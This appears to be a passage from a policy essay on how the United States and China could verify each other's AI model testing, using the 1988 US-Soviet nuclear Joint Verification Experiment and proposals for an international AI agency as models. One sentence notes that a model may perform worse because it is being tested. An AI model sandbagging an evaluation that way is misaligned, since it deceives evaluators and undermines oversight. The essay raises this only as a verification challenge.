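Technical proof raises a similar problem, because the chip used in Google's enclave pilot came from Nvidia, an American company. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether US intelligence agencies could get the chip to sign a false statement. If a Chinese manufacturer offered a comparable chip, the developer could run the test on both, and anyone faking the result would have to compromise both chips.

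### How Americans and Soviets measured each other's bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in the 1980s over nuclear tests. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it. The Reagan administration suspected that some Soviet explosions were over the limit. It had to estimate their size from distant seismographs, and it thought the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. An explosion estimated at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

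American officials wanted to measure explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Workers lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, the shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how fast it shortened. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster. Soviet officials preferred seismographs, which don't require foreigners to work at the test site with drilling equipment.

They settled the argument by trying both methods in both countries. They called this the Joint Verification Experiment.

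| | Nevada, 17 August 1988 | Semipalatinsk, 14 September 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Who exploded the bomb | United States | Soviet Union |
| What the visitors measured | Soviet specialists measured the shock wave on site | American specialists measured the shock wave on site |
| What the hosts measured | The same shock wave, with their own equipment | The same shock wave, with their own equipment |
| Measurements from a distance | Both countries' seismic stations | Both countries' seismic stations |

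The governments also exchanged data on earlier explosions, which helped each calibrate its seismographs. The rock under Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion at Semipalatinsk looks larger from a distance than one of the same size in Nevada. Many seismologists had argued that Americans were overestimating Soviet bombs for this reason.

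In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty. It allowed each side to take on-site measurements of the other's explosions if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site if they were planned to exceed 35. To address the fear of spying equipment, the protocol required visitors to bring two identical sets of instruments and let the hosts choose which set to use and which to examine. The Senate then approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, and it took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test two months earlier.

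An AI version could use one American and one Chinese open-weight model. Each institute would run its own cyber test and the other's on both models. If the models scored 60 and 40 percent on the American test and 45 and 30 percent on the Chinese test, the Chinese test might simply be harder. If the tests ranked the models in opposite orders, the institutes could look for a cause, such as the language of the instructions. They could write the rules for unreleased models afterward, as the nuclear negotiators did. Visiting testers could also copy the rule about two sets of instruments by bringing two identical laptops and letting the host take one apart.

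Scientists could start before their governments do. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up seismographs near Semipalatinsk under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, two years before the two governments ran their own experiment.

### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection fails

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control "has some merit". It is most convincing for the large data centres that train frontier models, which need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. It is weaker for the models themselves, because a finished model is a file that someone can copy, and testing one copy doesn't show what has happened to the others.

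AI capability also has no fixed unit like the kiloton, and institutes are still arguing over how to score an agent that completes half a cyberattack. Unlike a bomb, a model may perform worse because it is being tested.

Secret research is also harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Training and testing the finished model at full scale would still take much more equipment, so a hidden project to build a frontier model would be easier to detect than one to improve an existing model.

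The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a limited model for AI testing between the United States and China. It mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the two most powerful countries first. The United States and China let the IAEA inspect only civilian sites that they have offered, not their weapons laboratories.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would remain responsible for their own developers. They would assess risks before large training runs, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a dangerous model could be released. The agency would align these national systems, check that they worked, and help countries share research and the benefits of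 AI.

Belfield sets out five phases for the agency:

1. Safety institutes carry out the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They develop their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on inspection rules.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries follow the rules.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

A separate agreement would give countries a reason to join by letting only those with a regulatory system certified by the agency import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because the supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Goods on the main nuclear export list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The agency could concentrate on the five to ten companies that can afford frontier training. Belfield expects building the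 institutions to take years or decades, and acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if new algorithms or distributed training made large clusters of chips unnecessary.

Institutes have since done much of the first two phases, but without China in the Network. Advanced chips could still tempt Beijing, since its leading developers rely heavily on Nvidia-class hardware. But Washington would have to sell China, once certified, the chips it now withholds to protect its lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department instead tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If that effort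 succeeds, American chips will become a weaker incentive.

Belfield also proposes a joint American and allied project to build frontier models, in which agreements with adversaries come only in the last phase. Chinese officials would probably doubt that the agency was neutral if its most powerful members were also running that project.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The US and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, then did not hold another for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Sun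 Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, expected them to exchange experience on subjects such as youth employment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Neither Bessent nor Sun mentioned the two countries testing each other's models.

In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that the countries had held their first AI dialogue (presumably the first since the May agreement). Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes as unclear which incidents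 would count and what each side would have to disclose.

Testing has reached the agenda, but only as an exchange of methods. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could lead to a joint protocol, but it would give neither country access to the other's models.

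Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of the guardrails or when the countries would negotiate them. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety risks and on keeping AI under human control. There is no public confirmation that the two sides exchanged testing methods in Shenzhen, and no sign that they discussed testing each other's models.

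The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it on television, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A promise about testing would need written terms, because the institutes can't compare scores until someone has specified what to measure.

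A Chinese proposal would start at about that point, with the two countries agreeing on terms for the risks without sharing model weights. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and shared terms could help prevent misunderstandings. Kimmel warns that Chinese and American officials can both call for "secure and controllable" AI while one means protecting users and the other means protecting the country from foreign technology. But agreeing on terms wouldn't show whether a particular model was dangerous, so testing would have to follow fairly soon.

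Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September that governments proceed in a similar order. They would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments, Roytburg reports.

Past talks between the United States and China are discouraging. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese military didn't connect a call from the American defence secretary on a line set up for emergencies. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies, but then couldn't agree on intent. Kimmel uses these cases to warn about AI talks. The dispute over intent is a good reason to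 base a testing agreement on things both sides can count.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. They recommend regular talks about AI incidents, drawing on an agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. A yearly joint test of a public model would fit those conditions quite well.

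Weak bureaucratic capacity may also stall an agreement that both leaders want. Kimmel writes that both governments are still working out their positions and recruiting experts, while much of the knowledge they need is in companies, universities and think tanks. After a president announces guardrails, negotiators still have to agree on the token limits, the security rules and what to do when two scores differ. CAISI has no permanent director, and China's counterpart to the foreign institutes had no visible staff of its own in 2025. Kimmel recommends asking outside experts for public comments and starting with a working group on one or two subjects.

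The shortage of staff is probably easier to fix than Trump's reluctance to "open it up", which is a matter of policy. Either government could hire or borrow a few dozen specialists within months if its leaders cared enough. Still, the shortage is a good reason to begin with the simplest design. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could approve a joint test of two open-weight models without revealing secrets or waiting for a treaty.
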